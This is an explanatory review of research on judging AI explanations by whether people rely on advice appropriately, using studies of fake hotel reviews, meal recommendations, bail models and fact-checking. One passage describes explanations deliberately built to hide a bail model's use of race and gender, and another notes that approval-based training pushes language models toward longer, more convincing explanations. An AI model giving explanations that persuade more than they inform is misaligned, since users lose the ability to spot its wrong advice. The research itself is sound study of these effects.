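# Evaluating AI explanations by appropriate reliance rather than by trust or satisfaction

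## AI advice, explanations, trust and reliance

Some AI systems recommend an answer, called *advice*, and leave the decision to a person. Such systems advise doctors in breast cancer screening and lenders on loan applications. Many also give an *explanation*, which is whatever appears alongside the advice to show why the system gave it. People rely on a system appropriately when they follow its correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. Researchers who evaluate explanations by this standard look at the decisions people make. The older and still more common practice is to ask people how much they trust the system or how satisfied they are with its explanations.

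### One case: is this hotel review genuine?

A person reads a glowing review of a Chicago hotel and has to decide whether its author stayed there. An AI system labels the review "fake" and highlights a few words in the text. The person can accept the label or keep their own opinion.

Researchers often use the task of telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, because they know the right answers. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) collected 400 five-star reviews of 20 Chicago hotels from the travel site TripAdvisor. They then paid 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, one dollar each to write a fake review, asking them to imagine they worked in the hotel's marketing department. The "genuine" label is less certain than the "fake" one, because nobody can vouch for every TripAdvisor author,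 so the researchers excluded reviews by first-time authors to reduce the risk of including fakes. Three students who judged 160 of the reviews got between 53% and 62% right, compared with about 50% for guessing. One of them called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake. A text classifier, a program that learns to sort texts from labelled examples, got nearly 90% right.

In two later experiments, people judged reviews with advice from such a classifier and made the final decision themselves. The classifier in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) was right on 87% of the reviews held back from its training. The one in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) had a general accuracy of 86%, but the researchers chose reviews so that half of the verdicts participants saw were wrong. Lai and Tan's classifier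 was far more accurate on average than people without help, who got 51.1% right, but it was still wrong about one time in eight, and participants had little independent means of spotting its mistakes. That makes the task somewhat extreme, since a radiologist, for example, brings much more expertise to a scan than most people bring to a hotel review.

### Kinds of explanation

*Feature importance* weights each part of the input, such as a word in a text or a region in an image, by its influence on the verdict and displays the parts with the largest weights. In each review, Lai and Tan shaded the ten highest-weighted words blue, using darker shades for larger weights. Schemmer and colleagues used LIME, which approximates a complicated model near a single case with a simple linear one, and also showed which way each word pushed the verdict.

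An explanation by *similar examples* shows past cases that resemble the present one. Lai and Tan showed people the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake review from the classifier's training data. A *counterfactual* explanation gives a change to the input that would have reversed the verdict, for example that the classifier would have called the review genuine if the review had described the room's layout. A *written argument* gives reasons in ordinary prose, whether or not those reasons contributed to the verdict. In 2019, Lai and Tan could only suggest such narratives for future work, but language models now write them on request.

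These are all local explanations, meaning that each one explains a single verdict. A global explanation describes how the model works as a whole.

When an explanation highlights a word that influenced the classifier, the person still has to judge whether that word is good evidence that a review is fake. Sometimes people manage this. One of Lai and Tan's participants noticed that the fake review in a training example was full of "my" and "I", and looked for the same pattern in later reviews. Lai and Tan suspected that without those training examples the highlighting might not have helped at all.

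### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

The standard definitions of trust and reliance come from research on autopilots and industrial control systems. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that follows. Lee and See connect the two through a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

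They insisted on this because earlier writers had defined trust variously as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the act of depending on somebody. If trust is the act itself, then everything else that changes the act, including the operator's workload and confidence in their own skill, can be mistaken for trust.

Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but do not have time to engage it. A person may also think highly of the review classifier but overrule it on a hotel where they stayed last week. In Schemmer and colleagues' example of reliance without trust, a bank customer does not trust the adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option available. Someone who finds the classifier's highlighted words baffling has the same reason to follow it if they know their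 own guess is little better than chance.

In some of the findings that Lee and See collected, people's behaviour was the opposite of what their attitudes would suggest. In a 1993 experiment, people who scored high on complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for those who scored low. In another study, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were then more likely to reject the automated aids. These results come from particular conditions (in the 1993 experiment, the automation's reliability stayed constant). People tend to rely on automation they trust, and Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it.

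Lee and See call trust well *calibrated* when its level matches what the automation can do. Even if a person's trust in the review classifier is perfectly calibrated and their behaviour matches that trust, they know only that about 86 verdicts in 100 are right, not which 14 are wrong. To identify those, they need what Lee and See call specificity, meaning trust that varies with the function or the moment.

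Researchers still use "trust" and "reliance" inconsistently. Lai and Tan use "trust" for the percentage of verdicts that people followed, which is reliance in Lee and See's terms. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that measures of appropriate reliance are still fragmented and that "appropriate trust" and "appropriate reliance" are often used interchangeably. They also conclude that measurements of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

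### From misuse and disuse to over-reliance and under-reliance

The idea that people can rely on automation too much or too little is older than the research on explanations. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance *misuse* and called neglect or underuse *disuse*. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is a paper mill whose operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

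Parasuraman and Riley attribute disuse of automation mainly to false alarms, which they trace to designers who ignore how rare the condition being detected is. Suppose a fault is present in one check out of a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of normal checks. It will give about ten false alarms for every real one. Operators may understandably start to ignore such an alarm, but doing so is a mistake when the fault is real.

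Misuse and disuse describe how a person uses a whole system, often whether they leave it switched on. When a system gives advice, reliance is judged one decision at a time. *Over-reliance* is following incorrect advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate in a given case when the person does neither. For example, a person over-relies if they agree when the classifier labels a genuine review fake, and under-relies if they insist a review is genuine when the classifier has correctly labeled it fake.

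A person can also agree with AI advice by coincidence. Someone who would have called a genuine review fake anyway has not been misled by a classifier that makes the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues' two measures of reliance, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, therefore include only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice.

### Why maximum acceptance is the wrong goal

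Schemmer and colleagues describe much of the earlier research as trying to increase the amount of advice that people accept. That goal suits a seller of financial products who wants customers to follow its advice. It is a poor goal for a physician, who can miss a cancer they would have diagnosed unaided because the AI missed it. Even if the AI is better than the physician on average, a physician who accepts all its advice can never do better than the AI, because any knowledge they have that the AI lacks goes unused.

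*Complementary performance* is the name for doing better than that. The person and the AI together must outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. If P stands for performance, such as the share of correct decisions, the condition is

P(person with AI) > max[P(person), P(AI)].

In a hypothetical set of 100 reviews, the AI is right on 86 and the person is right on 55. The first figure matches the general accuracy of Schemmer and colleagues' classifier, and the second is about what their participants scored before they saw any advice.

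| | Person alone right | Person alone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 48 | 38 |
| **AI wrong** | 7 | 7 |

There are only two possible answers, so the person and the AI disagree on 45 reviews, and the AI is right on 38 of those. Someone who always accepts the AI's advice scores 86. Someone who accepts it only when it is correct, and otherwise keeps their own answer, scores 93, because both are wrong on the other seven reviews. If the person always keeps their answer when the AI agrees with it, their score is 86, plus the number of wrong verdicts they overrule, minus the number of right verdicts they overrule. A person who overrules the AI in all seven disagreements where it is wrong, but also in eight where it is right, scores 85, one below the AI alone. Settling every disagreement by tossing a coin would give about 70.

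Schemmer and colleagues concede that if an AI's errors are random, with no pattern that a person could detect, the person should always follow whichever is better on average, the AI or their own judgement. If the AI is better, that means accepting all of its advice. The case for judging each piece of advice separately depends on the AI making systematic errors that a person can learn to recognise. How often that holds in practice is an empirical question, and the evidence is not especially encouraging. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that human-AI teams do worse on average than the human or the AI alone, whichever is better.

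The room for improvement also varies by task. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), following earlier work, attributes it to differences in what the person and the AI know and in what they are good at. In the experiment in *Who Should I Trust* (2023), teams outperformed both the people and the AI, but only by about 3 to 4%, because there were few cases that only one of them could get right.

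Complementary performance and appropriate reliance are related but separate. A person may become much better at telling good advice from bad and still perform worse than a very accurate AI. Schemmer and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" only for levels of reliance that produce complementary performance. The case-by-case definition is more useful for evaluating explanations because it captures improvement that falls short of complementary performance. Complementary performance is also broader in one respect. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team can reach an answer that neither member proposed, for example by averaging two numerical estimates, whereas reliance is a choice between the person's answer and the AI's.

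### Helpful or convincing

An explanation can change reliance in two ways. It may show the reasons behind the advice, so that the person rejects advice whose reasons make no sense. Or the person may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and follow its advice more often whether it is right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues described both possibilities but declined to predict which would prevail when the advice was incorrect.

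Lai and Tan tested for the effect of mere presence by highlighting words at random. People followed the verdict significantly more often with random highlighting than with no highlighting at all. With the words that had really influenced the classifier, they followed it in 78.7% of cases, against 73.4% with the random ones, so the content of the explanation counted for something. But it is unclear what it counted for. Participants followed correct verdicts somewhat more than incorrect ones under every type of display, yet with the real highlighting that difference was not statistically significant. (The classifier was wrong on only about 42 of the 320 test reviews, so a modest difference could easily have escaped detection.)

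Participants' accuracy does not show whether the explanations helped. The classifier was right 87% of the time, so anything that makes people follow its advice more often, even random highlighting, will tend to make them more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) criticizes the earlier literature on the same grounds, noting that the studies in which explanations improved team performance all used an AI that was significantly more accurate than the people it advised. Asking participants whether they trusted the classifier would hardly have helped, because a persuasive display can raise trust without making anyone better at spotting a wrong verdict. The evaluation therefore needs a measurement that distinguishes helpful explanations from merely convincing ones.

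## What trust and satisfaction ratings measure, and why they favour persuasive explanations

Researchers usually measure trust and satisfaction with a questionnaire, even when they also measure behaviour. All 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had behavioural measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 also collected ratings. A rating is good evidence of how someone feels about a system but much weaker evidence of how well they decide with its help, partly because of the questions and partly because of what respondents are able to know.

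### The questionnaires

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed an Explanation Satisfaction Scale and a trust scale. It defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. To measure this, users rate eight statements from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"), for a total between 8 and 40. The trust scale also has eight statements, rated the same way. Most of them come from older questionnaires, including one by Jian and colleagues (2000) that is among the most widely used in research on automation.

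| Questionnaire | Sample statements |
|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale (2018) | "This explanation of how the [tool] works has sufficient detail"; "… seems complete"; "… is useful to my goals" |
| Recommended trust scale (2018) | "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable"; "I am wary of the [tool]"; "I like using the system for decision making" |
| Jian and colleagues' questionnaire (2000) | "The system is deceptive"; "The system is dependable"; "I can trust the system" |

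Jian and colleagues derived their statements from a cluster analysis of words related to trust, which produced six factors: fidelity, loyalty, reliability, security, integrity and familiarity. Several of the statements are unfavourable, so agreeing with them indicates distrust. Hoffman and colleagues report that the questionnaire is highly reliable statistically, meaning that people answer its statements consistently. They also complain that the first four statements seem to mean the same thing, and that nobody has explained what it would mean for a machine to have integrity.

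To test their own satisfaction scale, they asked 35 people at a meeting of researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. An index of agreement averaged between 0.43 and 0.60 in different professional groups, against a recommended minimum of 0.50. They then dropped a statement about irrelevant details because many people found it confusing. It was the only statement on which agreement would have counted against the explanation, so a user who agrees with everything now gives the explanation the highest possible score. They also calculated Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of how closely answers to different statements correlate, which was 0.86.

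In the second test, eight volunteers rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control and hurricane forecasting. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but, with eight people, only marginally significant. Eight statements cannot yield more than 40 points, so the volunteers presumably filled in a longer version. Hoffman and colleagues argued that the trust scale must be reliable and valid too because its statements resemble those of earlier scales, which is weaker evidence than a test of the scale itself.

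Nobody in these tests made a decision with AI advice. The tests support the claim that the statements are relevant to satisfaction and, more tentatively, that people give low scores to plainly poor explanations. Hoffman and colleagues claimed little more than this. In their model, satisfying explanations help users build an accurate picture of the system, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They present each link as a hypothesis and recommend measuring each stage separately.

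Two of the statements show that users can give high scores without judging the tool well. On the trust scale, users rate whether they can count on the tool "to be correct all the time". Someone who knows that a classifier is right 86% of the time should disagree, which lowers the trust score. On the satisfaction scale, users rate whether the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool. This is very close to the definition of appropriate reliance, but users are rating their own judgement, and someone who has just accepted several wrong verdicts without noticing will probably think their judgement is fine.

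### Why persuasive explanations score well

Users normally give one rating to a whole system, or to its explanations in general, after seeing a series of verdicts. That rating does not separate the right verdicts from the wrong ones. Unless somebody has told them the right answers, users cannot tell which verdicts were right, so they can only go by whether the explanations seemed clear and sensible and whether they agreed.

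In an invented example, an AI judges 100 hotel reviews and gets 80 right. Without an explanation, a person follows 70% of the right verdicts and 50% of the wrong ones. Explanation A is fluent and makes every verdict sound more plausible, which raises both percentages by ten points. Explanation B shows the AI's actual reasons. These look absurd in many of the wrong cases, so the person follows far fewer wrong verdicts but as many right ones as without an explanation.

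| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts followed (of 80) | 56 | 64 | 56 |
| Wrong verdicts followed (of 20) | 10 | 12 | 4 |
| All verdicts followed | 66 | 76 | 60 |
| Correct final decisions | 66 | 72 | 72 |

With A, the person agrees with the AI 76 times out of 100. With B they agree 60 times, which is less often than with no explanation at all, and they have also seen the AI make some ridiculous mistakes. If people trust a system more the more often it seems right to them, A will get the best rating and B the worst. Yet B is the only one that has helped the person tell right verdicts from wrong ones. (The number of correct decisions is 72 with either explanation, so it does not distinguish them.)

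The person in this example could reasonably trust the AI less after seeing explanation B, since they have learned something true about the AI. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) states the general rule that an explanation should raise trust and satisfaction only where the increase is justified. A single trust or satisfaction score does not show whether an increase was justified.

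Longer questionnaires that ask about several qualities separately may not solve the problem, because the answers tend to correlate. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed ratings of 30 scenarios and found that those with high satisfaction also got high marks for feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust. Good explanations may have all these qualities at once, but the same pattern would appear if people formed one overall impression and expressed it in every answer.

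### Explanations with no content, and explanations that hide the problem

The worry that people will accept any explanation at all goes back to a social psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked 120 people at a library copying machine for permission to go first. When the request was for a few pages, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, and 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush.

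In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea on an app that recommends meals. They asked 30 people, in three groups of ten, to put together a diet plan for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Everyone got the same recommendations. One group saw no explanations, and another saw real ones about calorie needs and nutritional values. The third saw "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but no content. For example, the app needed the mother's details because they were necessary for the algorithm.

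In the group without explanations, two people out of ten agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. Nine agreed in the placebic group, which received empty explanations, and all ten agreed in the group with real explanations. Eight people in the placebic group also felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six in the group with real explanations. However, four of those six agreed strongly, and nobody in the placebic group did.

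Behaviour changed too. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody chose it without an explanation, while four people chose it with a placebic explanation and four with a real one. However, the placebic text for the salad also promised that the recommendation would give the best result, and all four people who followed it mentioned wanting the best result for the mother. The promise may have persuaded them more than the empty "because" did. Each group had ten people, so Eiband and colleagues rightly called their results indications. They proposed that later experiments compare real explanations with placebic ones as well as with none, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of seeing any explanation.

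Plausible explanations do not always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest and gave some of them plausible but unfaithful explanations of the AI's predictions. Those participants followed the AI less often than participants who saw no explanation, and people tended to follow their own intuition. This may be partly because most people have opinions about pop songs, whereas few know what an algorithm does with somebody's height and weight.

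A misleading explanation can do more harm than an empty one, because it can make people trust a system they would reject if they knew how it worked. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) studied such explanations in *How do I fool you?*. They first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should and should not use to predict whether someone released on bail would flee or reoffend. The students were clearest that it should not use race or gender, and they most wanted it to use previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model from if-then rules that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted. It was right about 83% of the time.

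Next they wrote three explanations of this model. Each was a simpler set of rules that reproduced at least 97% of the model's predictions, a share researchers call the explanation's *fidelity*. They randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the model itself or one of the explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
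|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two desired facts | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 70% |
| Explanation with the two desired facts, without race and gender | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is very large, and the students' written reasons mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in what they saw. The result holds even though the researchers had warned the students that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

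An explanation can be highly accurate and still mislead because facts about a person are correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an extreme case. A model has two inputs, x₁, which users approve of, and x₂, which they want excluded, and the two are always equal in the data. The model predicts 1 whenever x₂ ≥ 0. An explanation that gives the rule as x₁ ≥ 0 reproduces every prediction, so its fidelity is 100%, yet it never mentions x₂. Correlations in real data are weaker, but postcodes, for example, can stand in for race in much the same way.

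The students applied a sensible standard to the information they had, but their ratings changed with the explanation while the model stayed the same. In a small follow-up, six other students could explore the model by requesting different explanations, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it.

### People preferred the explanation that exposed fewer errors

The law students judged a model as a whole and never used it on a case. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues compared ratings with decisions. Participants looked at 24 pictures of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients in each. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave its recommendation with one of two explanations. The "inductive" explanation showed four pictures of meals the AI considered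 similar and left people to draw their own conclusion. The "deductive" explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

The analysis covered 102 people. The 18 who worked without AI got 46% of the answers right, the 19 who got recommendations without explanations scored 68%, and the 65 who saw both kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session, scored 74%. Those 65 also rated and compared the two kinds.

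| | Similar pictures (inductive) | Ingredient list (deductive) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Chosen as the more helpful AI | 32% | 68% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Each question had two possible answers, so getting it right when the AI was wrong meant rejecting the advice. People did this 63% of the time with the similar pictures and only 48% of the time with the ingredient list, which they trusted more and found more helpful. A designer who chose between the two by questionnaire would have picked the one that led to more over-reliance. Overall accuracy would have shown almost no difference, since it works out from the table at about 74% and 73% with an AI that is right three times out of four.

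The researchers suspect that people found the ingredient lists tiring to check, so accepted the recommendation, and may also have taken the extra complexity as a sign of competence. The researchers repeated the experiment with a nearly identical setup and got the same main results.

Another version of the study used a proxy task, in which 183 people predicted what the AI would decide instead of making the decision themselves. Researchers often use such tasks to test whether an explanation helps people understand a system. People's preferences were reversed in this version, with slightly more trust in the AI that showed similar pictures (3.55 against 3.40) and 62% preferring to use it. Their predictions were equally accurate with both explanations, at 64%, so the proxy task did not reveal the difference that appeared when people made real decisions. In a third study, 11 people did the real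 task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar pictures, as in the proxy task. Talking through each decision probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. If so, ratings depend on how hard people are thinking when they use the system, and a laboratory interview may not predict what the same people would prefer at work.

Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen in which participants' confidence in their own performance was negatively associated with how well they actually did.

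### Ratings of language models

These early experiments used simulated systems or simple rules. Language models write fluent explanations and can make them as long or as confident as a user wants. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of explanation length and wording with 301 participants and three models that are now several generations old (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o). A model chose an answer to an exam or trivia question, then wrote an explanation for it. Participants read the question and the explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

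In one set of experiments, with 179 of the participants, the researchers tested three lengths of explanation and three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, even when it was no more accurate. Tuning a system to earn high confidence from its users would therefore favour longer explanations, and training language models on human approval creates the same pressure.

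Participants also overestimated how often the models' ordinary explanations accompanied right answers. However, the researchers had chosen questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and accuracy on them was only 50% to 63%. People used to better performance may have expected more, so this result needs some caution. This problem does not affect the comparison between long and short explanations.

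However, more text does not always please people. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an earlier experiment in which more complex explanations lowered satisfaction. Satisfaction with an explanation differs from confidence in the answer, and a long but readable paragraph may well raise confidence without being complex enough to lower satisfaction.

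Steyvers and colleagues also found that people's estimates improved when the explanation opened with tentative wording for answers in which the model had little confidence and confident wording for those in which it had a lot. Participants' confidence then matched the model's more closely, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. These confidence judgments are ratings too, but they are far more informative than a trust score because participants rated each answer separately and the researchers, who knew which answers were right, could check whether confidence was higher for those.

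In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) collected trust and satisfaction ratings and compared them with behaviour. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a language model's verdict, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that participants could open. The verdict was wrong for half of the claims. Participants chose between using the model's verdict and doing more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. A control group saw a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the percentage.

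| | Control | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness rating, 1 to 5 | 3.32 | 3.88 | 3.80 |
| Used the prediction when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Difference in percentage points | 37.3 | 36.6 | 39.3 |

People found both kinds of explanation significantly more helpful than the control sentence, but the differences in how often they used the predictions were small enough to be due to chance. The explanations did not raise trust ratings either, unlike those in the meal experiments. One possible reason is that about two-thirds of the participants opened both evidence documents for every claim. People in the control group did so more often than the others, which may have made up for not having an explanation.

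Participants also rated how useful the explanation was for each claim, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.30 when the AI was right and 4.56 when it was wrong. These per-claim ratings followed correctness to some extent, which a single rating at the end cannot do. But participants rated explanations lower on the claims where a warning would have been most valuable. Even the control sentence averaged 4.70, above the middle of the scale.

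Participants who trusted the AI more also used its predictions more often. The correlation was 0.425, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in use (0.425² ≈ 0.18). This is probably an underestimate, because eight decisions per person give only a rough measure of someone's habits, but most of the variation still has other causes. The correlation is with the use of predictions in general, so participants with more trust could have relied more on right advice, wrong advice or both.

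Warren and colleagues report a positive overall correlation between trust and agreement with the AI, but negative correlations within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). This could happen if the groups differed greatly on both measures, but they did not. The three figures average −0.29, which is exactly the correlation the paper reports between trust and the use of *evidence*, so they may be mislabelled.

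Sun, one of the researchers, reprints the study with the same figures in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). The thesis adds a test of over-reliance alone, which again found no significant difference between the groups. Sun also calls the trust score "subjective reliance", because the questionnaire, which covers people's beliefs and intentions, essentially measures how much they see themselves relying on the system. On that reading, the correlation of 0.425 is between how much people report relying on the AI and how much they do rely on it. One might have expected it to be higher.

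### What ratings are good for

The first argument for ratings is that they take less time and money to collect than measures of reliance. A questionnaire with eight statements takes a few minutes, while an experiment on reliance needs a realistic task, many participants and a set of cases whose right answers the researchers know. Buçinca and colleagues concede that testing every new idea this way is expensive and could slow the field down. In some settings, such an experiment is hardly possible. If a system advises on a treatment whose results take ten years to appear, nobody can yet tell whether its advice is right, but the doctors who use it can say today whether its explanations make sense to them.

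Ratings may also help predict whether people will use a tool, which matters because an unused tool can't improve decisions. Hoffman and colleagues recall that developers of early medical diagnosis systems added explanations because doctors would not accept a diagnosis on faith. They suggest that the most direct test of a system is how easily its intended users adopt it. Adoption has the same weakness as ratings when used to test appropriate reliance, and they acknowledge that shallow explanations may be enough to persuade many users. It is plausible that ratings predict adoption, and the correlation that Warren and colleagues found gives this some support. But their participants were choosing whether to use a prediction during a half-hour experiment, which is very different from keeping a tool for a year.

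Behavioural measures also miss things that matter in their own right. Two explanations can lead to the same decisions even if one is exhausting to read. In the proxy task with the meals, people predicted the AI's decisions equally well with both explanations but rated the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding. One of the fact-checking participants described some of the uncertainty explanations as "very contradictory and confused", which gives a designer a clearer idea of what to fix than a 32% acceptance rate does. Hoffman and colleagues point out that a system can make work more efficient but leave workers less contented.

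Some people need an explanation but have no decision to make. Someone who has been refused a loan has no advice to accept or reject, so there is no reliance to measure. The explanation is largely meant to help them understand the reasons and feel that the lender has treated them with respect, and the obvious way to find out whether it does is to ask them. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) distinguishes satisfaction, comprehension and team performance as levels of evaluation, and uses only the first two when an explanation is not meant to improve team performance. That seems right, provided that nobody cites the satisfaction scores as evidence of better decisions. Comprehension also needs its own test, because people can feel they understand something when they don't, as those who felt enlightened by the diet app's empty explanations did.

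For systems that do give advice, ratings are most useful early in design, for finding explanations that people cannot follow or will not read. They become more informative if researchers collect them for each piece of advice and compare them with whether the advice was right, as Steyvers and colleagues did, or include a placebic explanation as a baseline. Hoffman and colleagues recommend repeating trust questions during an experiment, since trust changes as people see more of a system. Ratings can also help researchers interpret behaviour they have measured separately. In the fact-checking experiment, people with less trust in the AI made more use of the evidence, and one of them explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A designer who saw only the low trust score might have tried to raise it, unaware that these people were using the evidence more.

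## How a reliance experiment is run

Researchers who measure reliance usually use a *two-step protocol*, in which each participant decides every case twice, once before seeing the AI's advice and once after. In a *one-step* experiment, participants see the advice together with the case and decide only once.

### One trial, step by step

With hotel reviews, a two-step trial goes like this:

1. The participant reads the review without any advice, labels it genuine or fake, and rates their confidence, perhaps from 1 to 7.
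2. The AI's verdict appears, with or without an explanation depending on the participant's group.
3. The participant keeps or changes the label and rates their confidence again.

The researchers know the right answer, so they can record whether the first decision, the advice and the final decision were each right. They can use the confidence ratings to detect when advice affects someone without changing their label. For example, someone who was unsure whether a review was fake may become certain when the AI agrees.

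### Judges and human advisers

Psychologists developed this procedure to study advice between people. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced the judge-advisor system, in which a "judge" is responsible for a decision and one or more "advisors" make recommendations. The judge usually forms an opinion alone, hears the advice, and can then revise it. The procedure removes most of the conversation that normally surrounds advice, so researchers can isolate the effect of the advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the idea of recording an initial decision from a 2001 paper by Sniezek and Van Swol.

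Gino (2008) notes that judges in these experiments either choose between options or make an estimate. For estimates, researchers often calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, hears an advisor say 600, and settles on 450. The judge has moved 50 km of the 200 km towards the advisor's estimate, so the weight is 50/200 = 0.25.

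Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), in *Advice taking and decision-making*, reviewed the first decade of this research. People generally make better decisions with advice, but they give their own first opinion more weight than it deserves. One proposed cause is that they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the advisor's. If so, an explanation that supplies the advisor's reasons should make people follow advice more often, even when the advice is wrong, as long as the reasons sound good.

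In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues examined 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020 and found two distinct streams, laboratory experiments and observational research in organisations. The two-step protocol comes from the laboratory experiments, where the experimenter decides when the advice arrives.

### Persuasion or coincidence

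Without a first decision, researchers cannot tell whether the advice persuaded someone or merely matched what they already thought. If the hypothetical person who is right on 55 of 100 reviews ignores the AI that is right on 86, they still agree with it on 55 reviews, because both are right on 48 and both are wrong on seven. In a one-step experiment, the person appears to have accepted seven of the AI's 14 wrong verdicts, an over-reliance rate of 50%, although the AI influenced none of their decisions. A two-step experiment shows that they were already wrong on those seven reviews before they saw the advice.

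Schemmer and colleagues also consider the distinction ethically important. If an AI leads a competent doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, the hospital has reason to change the AI or its explanations, whereas the AI has only failed to help if the doctor would have made the same mistake alone.

According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), the first decision also lets researchers calculate how well someone could have done by optimally combining their own judgement with the AI's.

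But even a two-step experiment can miss some of the AI's influence when the AI agrees with the person. Someone who doubts a wrong first answer might have rechecked it, but doesn't because the AI gives the same answer. The final answer is the same as the first, so the effect of the advice can show up only in the confidence ratings.

### Comparison groups

The measured effect of an explanation depends on the comparison group. A full experiment has four groups, and each comparison between them isolates a different effect.

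| Groups compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| No advice and advice alone | The effect of the advice |
| Advice alone and advice with an empty explanation | The effect of seeing any explanation |
| Advice with an empty explanation and advice with a real one | The effect of the explanation's content |

Many experiments have fewer groups. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, compared advice alone with advice plus highlighted words. They had no control like Lai and Tan's random highlighting or the diet app's empty explanations.

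A group without advice is less necessary in a two-step experiment, because participants' first decisions already indicate how well people do alone. However, participants who know that advice is coming may put less effort into their first decision. Their unaided score will then be too low, and the AI will seem to have helped more than it did. Researchers can detect this only by including a group that never expects advice.

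### How often the AI is wrong

An experiment produces very little data on over-reliance if the AI's advice is wrong only as often as it would be in real use. If a classifier is right 86% of the time, a participant who judges 16 reviews will see about two wrong verdicts. People judging these reviews alone are right about half the time, so on average only one of the two wrong verdicts will contradict a correct first answer.

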